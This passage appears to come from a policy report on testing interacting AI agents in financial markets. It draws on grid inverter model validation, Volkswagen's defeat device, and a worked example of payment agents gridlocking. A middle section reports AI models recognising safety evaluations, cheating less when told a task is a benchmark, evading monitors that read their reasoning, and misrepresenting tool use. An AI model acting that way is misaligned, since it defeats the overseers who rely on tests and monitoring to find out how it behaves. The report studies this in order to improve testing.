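A single controller nearly removes the error on its first try, but two acting together both correct the same error, so they overshoot and then overshoot again in the other direction. Real controllers adjust continuously and have limits, so the swings would eventually level off or the plants would disconnect.

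Inverters can also fail together without reacting to one another, a form of herding caused by a shared design. A short circuit briefly lowers the voltage over a wide area, and inverters are set to *trip* (disconnect) when their measurements look dangerous. If many have the same oversensitive setting, they may all trip at once, cutting the power supply when it is most needed.

### Running rivals' models together

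Before a plant connects to the grid, its owner obtains a model of the equipment from the manufacturer and adds the settings for the site. Conventional grid models recalculate about four times per cycle, which is too coarse for many inverter controls. *Electromagnetic transient* (EMT) models use much shorter steps and can include the manufacturer's actual control code. The manufacturer encrypts the model or compiles it into a form that only a computer can read. AECOM's *EMT and RMS Model Requirements* (2017) describes a complete "black box" as a model in which the user sees only the inputs and outputs.

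The operator then places the new model in a simulation of the grid with models of the neighbouring plants. The operator simulates events such as short circuits and checks whether the plants stay connected and the voltage settles. If not, the new plant's owner can change its settings, or the operator can limit how many inverters run at once.

Australia's grid operator, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), does this on a large scale. *Australian Experience with EMT Applications to Power System Modelling* (Ramamurthy, 2024) describes a simulation with 135 detailed models of inverter-based plants, which takes just under an hour to simulate 30 seconds.

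AEMO used such a simulation in West Murray, an area over 500 km from any major conventional power station, with more than 2,000 megawatts (MW) of solar, wind and battery plants. The voltage there oscillated after faults. The simulation reproduced the oscillations and showed that running fewer inverters would reduce them, so AEMO imposed temporary limits. Engineers then used the simulation to find better control settings for the plants involved, and AEMO lifted the limits.

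The joint test therefore supported the claim that one design was better than another, and events on the real grid had already shown that the failure was possible. No plant owner could have run this test without the neighbours' models. However, the simulation explained a known problem, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

### Who can demand a model, and who can look inside

Grid operators have leverage to obtain models because a plant needs permission to connect. Australian law also requires models to be supplied. The *National Electricity Amendment (Generating System Model Guidelines) Rule* from AEMC, the country's energy rule-maker, lets the grid operator AEMO obtain encrypted models and, in certain circumstances, their source code. Other companies entitled to a model receive only a black-boxed copy, according to AEMO's *PSMG Draft Determination and Report*. AEMC's *Confidentiality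 Arrangements in Respect of Information Required for Power System Studies* (2009) already allowed the operator to pass on a manufacturer's code only in compiled or encrypted form.

AEMO also lets developers test their own designs against the rest of the grid. In AEMO's *Connections Simulation Tool*, a model of the developer's plant runs on one server and AEMO's model of the grid runs on another. The two models exchange measurements as if a power line joined them, and the developer sees only the point where its plant connects. A financial firm would need something close to this to test its agent against agents it neither owns nor controls.

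AEMO (2023) reported that 14 organisations had signed up for the tool in the year after its launch, but only two were actively using it. Those users said it had helped their applications. Britain's grid operator, NESO, is developing a similar tool, partly to avoid negotiating a separate non-disclosure agreement for each study.

Some people in the industry think the secrecy is excessive. ARENA's *Create an open NEM network model* (2025), a proposal from Australia's renewable energy agency, would keep modelling information confidential only where strictly necessary. A consultancy that co-sponsored the proposal complained that the current rules cause inefficiencies in its daily work. The consultancy belongs to a group that sells grid simulation software, so it may also have a commercial interest in wider access.

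### The Odessa disturbances

On 9 May 2021, a part failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit. A circuit breaker cleared it within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the grid, and its regional counterpart, gives the losses:

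| Source | Output lost |
|---|---|
| Gas-fired plant where the fault began | 192 MW |
| Solar plants | 1,112 MW |
| Wind plants | 36 MW |
| Total | 1,340 MW |

The total is about the output of a large power station. Some of the affected solar plants were up to 200 miles away. The solar and wind plants' own controls and protective settings had reduced their output or disconnected them, although the short circuit had not cut any of them off from the grid. For instance, some inverters had failed to track the timing of the grid's voltage, and others had detected a very brief overvoltage.

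The investigators listed nine causes of solar tripping from this and earlier events. Conventional models could accurately represent only one of them, while EMT models could represent eight. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had EMT models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants but had not validated any of them. Several plants tripped in ways that the models had not shown in earlier quality tests. The models appeared to lack protective limits that manufacturers had hard-coded into the inverters. ERCOT had not had time to compare each plant's model with the event, so the investigators could not say how many of the 15 would have failed to reproduce it.

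Most owners did not know that their plants had behaved abnormally until someone else investigated. They had documents showing that their protective settings complied with the rules, but as NERC and Texas RE put it, plants were "audited on their documentation, not on their performance".

ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022) estimates that a second fault near Odessa, in June 2022, caused 14 solar sites to lose 1,709 MW, over 50% more than was lost in 2021. Nine of the 14 had also lost output the year before, and their known problems had not been fixed.

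NERC's investigators argued that EMT studies before connection should have found all these problems. If so, Odessa was mainly a failure to test individual plants with good models. An accurate model of one plant, given a realistic voltage dip, would have shown that the plant would trip. A joint test would also have shown how much power the grid would lose when many plants tripped together. But if all 15 models had omitted the same kind of protection, running them together would have produced a falsely reassuring result.

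### Records that did not match the equipment

Some models were wrong simply because their settings differed from those at the plants. For 150 plants, NERC (2025) compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in the owners' model files and in the models of the wider grid.

| Setting | Field matches owner's model file | Field matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
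| Voltage that starts its low-voltage response | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage that starts its high-voltage response | 52% | 37% |

For the low-voltage setting, the model values that owners entered on a form matched their model files 93% of the time, so an auditor who compared only those two records would have thought the data was good. The field figures may also contain mistakes, since many owners needed help from manufacturers or consultants to complete the form. But an owner who does not know a plant's real settings cannot confirm that its model is accurate.

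The survey also showed how far one manufacturer's mistake could spread. Five manufacturers accounted for 83% of the capacity.

### How a recording tests a sealed model

An engineer can test a sealed model without opening it. During a real fault, a recorder at the plant stores the voltage and the plant's response. The engineer feeds the recorded voltage into the model and compares its output with the plant's recorded response. If the real plant tripped and the model stayed connected, the model is missing something or has the wrong settings. AEMO's engineers do this for individual plants and then recreate the whole disturbance with all the plants' models running together.

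AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) require a plant's measured output to differ from the model's prediction by no more than 10% of the total change in 95% of the samples taken during the disturbance. If the model predicts a drop from 100 MW to 40 MW, the total change is 60 MW, so the allowed difference is 6 MW. Owners must also test the plant on site after building it and base the most important parts of the model on those tests where possible.

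A fixed recording is an advantage here, although it is a weakness in tests of trading algorithms. The engineer is checking whether the model responds as the plant did to the same voltage, and replaying the recording gives the model the voltage the plant received.

A match is good evidence only for similar disturbances. If a protective setting acts when the voltage falls by half, comparing the model with a recording of a 20% dip will not show that the setting is missing from the model. Operators therefore need to keep collecting recordings, particularly of severe faults.

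### From advice to obligation

For years NERC relied mainly on guidelines, which many plant owners did not follow. In October 2023, the US energy regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), issued Order 901, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources*, which directed NERC to write mandatory standards on data sharing, model validation, grid studies and plant performance.

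In 2025, NERC issued its most serious kind of alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, which reports more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in major events since 2016. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own studies afterwards. NERC urged owners to obtain evidence from manufacturers that their models match measured behaviour, and to track updates to the inverters' built-in software, because updates can reset a plant's settings to the factory defaults. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and answer NERC's questions, but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

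The binding standards came in stages, and by July 2025 FERC had approved three on monitoring and performance (Henry, 2026, *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*). Two of them require plants to stay connected through specified disturbances and owners to investigate and fix unexpected losses, according to MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*. These rules cover how a plant performs, which the earlier audits of documents had failed to assess.

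FERC approved five standards on data and modelling on 19 February 2026, almost ten years after the first of the major events. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes *verification*, which compares a model's structure and settings with the equipment's documents, from *validation*, which compares the model's simulated behaviour with measurements. A model can pass verification and fail validation if the documents omit one of the equipment's limits. Planners must now compare their models of the grid with its actual behaviour at least every 24 months.

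The new rules also require owners of inverter-based plants to supply EMT models, except for older plants whose manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators objected to the exception. They said it left them to find models for equipment they did not know and could not access, and gave manufacturers less reason to maintain their models. NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to stress the plant to learn how it behaves, which could endanger the grid. Planners could use a generic model instead, with settings from similar plants. FERC sided with NERC but required owners to document that the manufacturer's support had ended.

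The generic model is a stand-in, so it may lack the kind of hidden limit that mattered at Odessa. A financial regulator would face the same choice if a vendor went out of business while firms were still using its agents. The regulator could avoid this by requiring vendors to deposit a working copy of their agents in advance. NERC's alert suggests a weaker measure, in which owners include support for the model in their contracts with manufacturers.

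### Where the parallel breaks

An inverter responds to a small number of physical measurements, mainly voltage and current. A tester could try every combination of 20 depths of voltage dip, 20 durations and four types of short circuit in 1,600 runs. Even if each run of the full Australian simulation took an hour, one set of computers would finish them all in about 67 days. An AI agent responds to language, and no tester can try every message it might receive. Two messages with the same meaning may also produce different actions.

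Engineers also know the physical laws that connect one plant to another, so if the models of the plants and power lines are right, the simulation can calculate how a change at one plant affects the voltage at the next. Nobody has an equally reliable equation for how other participants will respond to an agent's order or message, so market simulators have to assume one, and they have few recordings of AI agents in a crisis to check it against. Grid operators can collect evidence to check their models without waiting for a disaster, because power lines suffer short circuits regularly.

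Inverters change rarely, yet their owners still lost track of the settings. American grid rules require comparisons every two years, and a vendor that updated an AI agent every month would release about 24 versions in that time. A financial regulator would need to check much more often, or require a new sealed copy with every significant update.

The AI tester has an easier job in one respect, because a sealed copy of an AI agent can be the same software that the firm uses, whereas an inverter model has to imitate hardware as well as software. The tester would still have to confirm that the copy matched the agent in use, for example by feeding the copy the inputs that the real agent received on a difficult day and comparing their actions over several runs.

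## Systems that recognise the test: diesel cars and AI models

A sealed copy of an agent can match the one a firm uses exactly and still mislead a regulator if the agent acts differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars acted differently during emissions tests for years, but they needed software written for the purpose. An AI model can recognise from context that it is being tested without anyone programming it to.

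### What the laboratory measured

In a standard emissions test, a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on a *chassis dynamometer*, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American city cycle, which lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and averages 21.2 mph. The pattern and the test conditions are public, so an independent laboratory can repeat the test and get a comparable result. But people almost never follow exactly that pattern in ordinary driving, so software can recognise it.

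Volkswagen's engine software checked data such as time and distance travelled, and turned down some of the emission controls when the data did not fit the test cycle. The controls were costly to run. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, if they had stayed fully on in normal use, the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000.

In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They compared the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, with the US limit of 0.07 grams per mile.

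| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

A car that emits 20 times the limit and is driven 12,000 miles a year releases about 17 kg of nitrogen oxides instead of less than 1 kg. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the limit outside the laboratory. Testing three cars was enough to show that the failure was possible and that one design did better than another, but not how many cars had the problem or why.

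According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. The company took more than a year to give one, admitting in September 2015 that its cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard and the number of vehicles at about 590,000, including larger models added later. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

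The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, but it was a mistake to assume that the cars would produce the same exhaust on the road. Repeating the test would only have produced more passes. Banks can also prepare for a stress test they know, but a car could change its behaviour once it left the laboratory.

Contag and colleagues later searched 926 versions of the engine software and found possible defeat devices, the regulators' term for such mechanisms, in 406 of them. They also found one in a Fiat. Bosch supplied the engine computer to both carmakers, and the researchers found strong evidence that it had also written the code that each carmaker then enabled. One supplier can therefore put the same hidden behaviour into competitors' products. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs, as with a sealed vendor model, is unlikely to find such code by running the test that the code is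 designed to recognise.

### Taking the test onto the road

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its regular checks. It warned manufacturers that it might test cars under driving patterns and conditions outside the standard test cycle.

Europe made a road test a condition of approval. Officials had begun preparing it before the scandal, and it became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through towns and on country roads and motorways, with no fixed pattern of speeds for software to recognise.

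Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests because traffic and weather vary and portable instruments are less accurate. The EU at first let diesel cars emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and later cut this to about 114, or 1.43 times the limit. The rules also restrict the temperature, altitude and driving style of the tests, so a manufacturer can still tune a car to do well within the permitted range and worse outside it. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market.

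### AI models that notice tests

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about tests, and many AI tests are recognisable as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognises them. They gave separate copies of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had classified the task as an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

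| Source of the records | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations replayed with the model | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for gaming the grader | 100% | 1.20% |

The copies relied largely on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Ordinary coding and mathematics tests were almost as easy to spot. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it seldom mentioned being tested in its reasoning while working on tests for gaming the grader. Either it rarely considered whether it was being tested, or it did so without writing it down.

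Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, also reported increased signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being tested.

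The 96% figure is easy to misread, because a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary work, since a model that raises the possibility just as often there has not learned to recognise tests. Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model often reasoned that real people were part of a simulation.

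### From suspicion to changed behaviour

Volkswagen's software did harm only because it changed the emissions controls when it recognised a test. A regulator likewise needs to know whether AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and the evidence that they do is thinner.

Anthropic has a partial measure of how awareness of a test affects a model's choices. Its auditors use tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model then scores each test record for whether that awareness shaped a real choice. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records reached the threshold, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. A score of this kind could cover an agent that became more honest, less honest, or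 merely more cautious.

To measure the effect, an experimenter can change whether the model believes it is being tested and hold everything else the same. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes this kind of evidence. Removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. A model that recognises a test would then look better than it is, as the diesel cars did.

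*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that points the same way. In it, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When an added sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

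Researchers at OpenAI found that tests can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

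That may explain part of the apparent conflict with peralice's result. The sentence that reduced Fable's cheating stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. The two experiments also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

Regulators therefore cannot correct for the problem by marking every result down, but they could ask the tester to run each scenario with and without a statement of what the test measures. If an agent sells the same amount both ways, its suspicions probably matter little. If its sales halve when the statement is included, the result without the statement may depend on what the agent guessed. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude encourages it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and this comparison would show how far the training has worked.

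### One suspicious agent in a joint test

A simulated market offers many clues that could reveal the test to an AI agent. Prices may not fit the news, the companies may be made up, and a dozen unfamiliar agents may start trading at the same moment. Replaying a real crisis instead can add another clue, because a language model's training data may include accounts of the March 2020 market crash and how it ended.

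In a joint test, each agent's actions change the prices and messages that all the others receive, whereas one car's defeat device did not alter another car's exhaust. Suppose that in the earlier market, with a 2% shock and five agents that each have a *b* of 0.15, any agent that suspects a test holds its shares instead of selling.

| Agents that suspect a test | Total fall in the test |
|---|---|
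| None | 8% |
| One | 5% |
| Two | 3.6% |
| All five | 2% |

In a test of one agent alone, the same change would have reduced the fall only from 2.35% to 2%. In the joint test, a single agent that suspects it is being tested reduces the fall by three percentage points, so the other four firms receive results from a market milder than the real one. If one of their agents would sell everything after a 6% fall, the firm that owns it would not find out, because the market in the test never falls that far. An agent that traded more recklessly because it thought nothing was at stake would distort the results in the other direction.

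More agents also mean more chances for one of them to notice the test. If each of ten agents independently had a 10% chance of suspecting a test, at least one would do so in about 65% of runs. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the agents see the same odd prices, and agents built on the same model might all react to the same clue.

The tester could discard every run in which an agent wrote that it suspected a test. With those figures, that would leave about 35% of the runs. It would probably also remove many of the runs with extreme prices, which a stress test most needs, because extreme prices look more artificial than calm ones. An agent might also suspect a test without writing it down. Researchers have mostly measured recognition in models tested one at a time, so the size of the effect in a market of several vendors' agents is unknown.

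### Making the test look real

The obvious remedy is a more convincing test. Williams and colleagues tried this with AI agents that write software, using about 120,000 records of work done for OpenAI's staff. When an agent opened a file or called an online service, a second model simulated the reply. A judge model then compared the simulated session with the original and tried to pick out the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past replies and read-only versions of online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

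This is encouraging, but it depended on detailed records of one company's own systems. A financial regulator would also need believable replies from other firms' agents, the part of the market it knows least about. Even when a test is realistic, it is unclear what a staged temptation proves. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a review based partly on 25 expert interviews, found that experts disagree about whether evidence from such set-ups is meaningful. Breeden cited this review when she warned central bankers that some models behave differently in tests.

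### Replaying real records

Another approach is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, used those rates as forecasts, and compared them with the rates in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. As the table above shows, GPT-5.2 treated replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones.

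In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. But replay did not clearly predict GPT-5.4's exact rates better than a simple forecast of no change. Its worst error was on how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

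Replaying real conversations gives better evidence for a claim about a failure rate than testing invented scenarios, because the sample comes from real use and someone later checks the forecast. Grid engineers check their models against real faults in the same way. The method works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

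Another obstacle is that the best records are private. Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection of older conversations, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator with the power to demand firms' records could make more accurate forecasts than an outside researcher.

The main limitation for a joint test is that the method replays one reply at a time. A regulator could put a new trading agent into the first minute of a recorded sell-off and see what it does. After that, the record no longer applies, because other traders would have reacted to the new agent's actions, and a simulation has to supply the rest.

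### Measuring agents in use

The nearest equivalent of an on-road emissions test is to measure what agents do in the real market. OpenAI already combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, replay, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Breeden argued in June that the question for financial stability now includes whether the system can observe and contain the behaviour of firms' models.

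Suppose a joint test put each agent's *b* at 0.10, but records from real trading on days with small falls put it at 0.15. In a market of five such agents, the test would predict a 4% fall after a 2% shock, while the real fall would be 8%. As with the cars, this gap would be reason to demand an explanation, even if neither the regulator nor the firm knew whether the agents had recognised the test.

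Orders and payments are better evidence of an agent's behaviour than its written reasoning. AISI found in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and OpenAI's system card reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra had become better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An exchange or payment network records the transaction whatever the agent wrote beforehand, but the record comes too late if nobody can stop or reverse the payment.

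Measuring behaviour in use also reveals less about AI agents than it did about cars. Volkswagen's cars polluted on ordinary drives, so researchers could find the problem on any dry day with a portable instrument. An agent that behaves well until prices are down 6% will show no problem for as long as the market stays calm. A regulator could limit how much money new agents control until they have traded through more turbulent days, but it would have to wait for such days to occur.

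## A worked example: testing payment agents from ten vendors

Suppose a regulator orders every large bank to test the AI agent that manages its payment cash and to run it against the agents of the banks it pays. Economists have already tried out one such agent alone, and the amount of work needed to test many together is easy to calculate.

### One agent managing one bank's cash

Large banks pay one another through *real-time gross settlement* systems, such as CHAPS in Britain and Fedwire in the United States, which settle each payment individually and immediately. A bank gets cash for the day from the central bank in exchange for collateral, which is costly to tie up. It can also reuse money it receives from other banks. Its cash manager decides how much cash to start with and when to send each payment. Paying early may leave too little cash for an urgent payment, but paying late also has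 costs.

In the BIS working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave these decisions to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model. They told it to act as a bank's cash manager, described a situation in a few sentences and asked what it would do. They tried each situation ten times, each in a new session.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
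|---|---|---|
| $10 of cash, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment next | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 of cash, a $1 and a $2 payment waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Starting cash costs 1.5%, with $5 to pay first, probably an urgent $10 next, and a 99% chance of receiving $5 each time | Start with $5 | 8 of 10 |

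When the model departed from its usual answer, it chose a more cautious one. It also stayed cautious when the question changed. In the simplest situation, it still held both $1 payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when the chance was 0.1%. Replacing "urgent" with "important", or changing the amounts from dollars to billions of dollars, made no difference.

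Aldasoro and Desai also let an agent complete an online form of similar questions by itself. When a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million, the agent tended to ask a person for help.

They conclude that a general-purpose model could handle routine cash management with a person overseeing it. The evidence is encouraging but thin. Even ten identical answers in ten runs are compatible with a model that answers differently a quarter of the time. The model also made a mistake in reaching one of its sensible answers. When it chose to start with $5, the summary of its reasoning included a shortage only if both incoming payments failed to arrive, and put the probability at 0.00045. But one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short of the urgent $10, so the true probability is about 0.018, 40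 times higher. Starting with $5 was still the cheapest choice at the stated costs, so a tester who checked only the answer would have missed the error.

That error concerned incoming money, which the experiment simplified most. Aldasoro and Desai told the model how likely it was to be paid. In a real payment system, that likelihood depends on what the other banks' agents decide.

### Everyone waits for everyone else

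Suppose three banks each hold £10m. Bank A owes bank B £8m, B owes C £8m, and C owes A £8m. To keep the full £10m available for a possible urgent payment, each bank's agent waits for incoming money before paying. No bank pays, so £24m of payments are stuck. If A sent its £8m, B could pass the money to C, and C could return it to A. That would settle all three debts and leave each bank with £10m again.

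This is called *gridlock*. Each agent is doing what o3 did with the two $1 payments, and any one of them tested alone would appear to manage cash prudently. Aldasoro and Desai considered only the agent's own costs and left gridlock to later research. In a policy brief about the experiment, they recommend simulations with many agents before any system-wide deployment and warn that similar models could produce correlated behaviour.

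Gridlock is useful to test for because the regulator can define it precisely. A run could count as a failure if, at a set hour, some payments are still waiting even though the banks could have settled them with the cash they already held between them. European rules on trading algorithms, by comparison, do not define the disorder that firms must avoid.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose banks use payment agents from ten vendors, and each vendor has three versions in use. That makes 30 *builds* (specific versions of specific agents), which can form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and far more groups of three or more. If each vendor replaces one build a month, ten of the 30 change each month, and any group that contains a new build needs another test.

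| Agents in the group | Possible groups | Groups to retest each month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 245 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 2,920 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 127,002 |

These counts leave out groups in which two banks use the same build, although a popular vendor's agent will often interact with copies of itself. Including those groups raises the number of pairs only to 465, but nearly doubles the number of groups of five, to 278,256. The counts also assume that every bank uses a build as the vendor supplied it. If banks write their own instructions or set their own limits, there are more than 30 agents to test.

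Testing every pair of agents can't replace testing larger groups. Suppose an agent stops paying whenever two banks are late in paying it. In a pair there is only one other bank, so the agent never stops. But if three such agents are tested together and each is slightly late in paying the other two, all three stop.

One way to avoid testing every group is to draw groups at random. If 300 randomly chosen groups of five never gridlock, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all groups would gridlock under the same conditions. But 1% of 142,506 groups is still about 1,400, and one of those could handle most of the country's payments.

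A better method is to find out which bank uses which build and test that combination, then test again whenever a bank changes its agent. This requires testing only the group that exists and a few that could soon exist, rather than thousands of possible groups. A bank can't do this alone because it doesn't know what its competitors have installed. Without that information, it would have to test its agent with each of the 29 other builds, or in all 23,751 groups of five that include it.

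### Counting the runs

Each pair or group needs more than one run because the agents' decisions and the conditions they face vary from run to run. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is why a rate of one in 1,000 required about 3,000 runs. To show that a pair of agents gridlocks in fewer than one run in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing 435 pairs this way would take about 13 million runs.

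The experiment, in which the model took between 5 and 55 seconds per decision, gives a rough estimate of the computing time. If each agent makes 20 decisions in a simulated day and takes 10 seconds over each, 13 million runs of two agents need about 165 years of agents' time. With 1,000 agents running at once, the test would take 60 days. By then each vendor would have replaced two of its three builds, and only 45 of the 435 pairs would still have both builds in use. With 10,000 agents the test would take six days, so a regulator could finish in time if someone paid for the computing.

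Even then, some bad pairs would pass by luck. If every pair gridlocked once in 10,000 runs on average, about 22 of the 435 would complete 30,000 runs without gridlocking.

The runs also have to be independent, and the cheapest way to produce them makes them less so. A tester might write 300 scenarios, each with its own opening balances and list of payments, and run each scenario 100 times. Runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike. If the correlation within a batch of *m* runs is *r*, the number of independent runs they are worth is approximately

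*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With an invented correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs count as 30,000 / 10.9, or about 2,750.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate supported if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 15,800 | Below 1 in 5,300 |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,750 | Below 1 in 920 |
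| 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 2,970 | Below 1 in 990 |

Running the same 300 scenarios ten times as often adds almost no information, because with this correlation, 300 scenarios can never provide more information than 3,000 independent runs. A regulator who reads that a vendor has completed 300,000 runs should therefore ask how many different scenarios those runs covered.

More modest claims need far fewer runs. Sixty runs of each pair, or 26,100 in all, would probably find any pair that gridlocks at least 5% of the time. On the same assumptions, 1,000 agents could complete them in about three hours. If one design gridlocks in 20% of severe scenarios and another in 10%, about 200 runs of each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

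### One in 10,000 of what?

If each run represents a business day, a pair with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would gridlock about once in 40 years. But if the agents in all 435 pairs dealt with each other every day and the pairs failed independently at that rate, there would be about 11 failures a year. The regulator should therefore set a target for the whole payment system and use it to calculate a target for each pair.

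The rate also depends on which scenarios the regulator chooses. Suppose the regulator writes 300 scenarios by hand and includes an outage at a large bank in half of them. The agents gridlock in 1% of the runs with an outage and never in the others, so the measured rate is one in 200, which reflects how common outages are in the regulator's list. The rate in real use would be one in 50,000 if such outages happen on one business day in 500, and one in 2,000 if they happen on one day in 20. The test result is consistent with both, so the regulator needs separate evidence on how often outages happen.

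A scenario that nobody wrote does not affect the measured rate, however common it is in practice. The regulator could instead draw days at random from payment records, but five years of records contain only about 1,250 business days. With the same correlation of 0.1, runs based on those days could never give more information than 12,500 independent runs, which would support a rate below about one in 4,200. The records would also predate the use of AI agents to decide when to pay.

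### Five routes to the other banks' agents

This counting assumes that the tester has the 30 builds. A bank has its own agent and five possible ways to access the others or something similar. None of the five could show that the system is safe, but they differ in which other claims they support.

| Route | What the firm sees | What stays hidden | Who must consent | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
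| Stand-in agents | Everything about its own substitutes | The real agents' prompts, tools, limits and updates | Nobody | A failure is possible, and one design beats another, with agents like the substitutes |
| Public access to vendors' models | The models' answers to the firm's own prompts | Other banks' prompts, tools and limits, and some updates | The vendors, through their terms of use | The same two claims, for agents built on those models |
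| Sealed vendor models | The actions of a working copy | Prompts and tools inside the copy, banks' limits, and updates since the copy | The vendors, and any bank whose settings the copy includes | The same two claims, and a failure rate for the tested builds and kinds of day |
| Shared site run by the regulator | Its own results and the combined results | Other firms' prompts, tools and limits, and updates since the test | The vendors and other banks, unless the law compels them | All three claims, for the tested groups and kinds of day |
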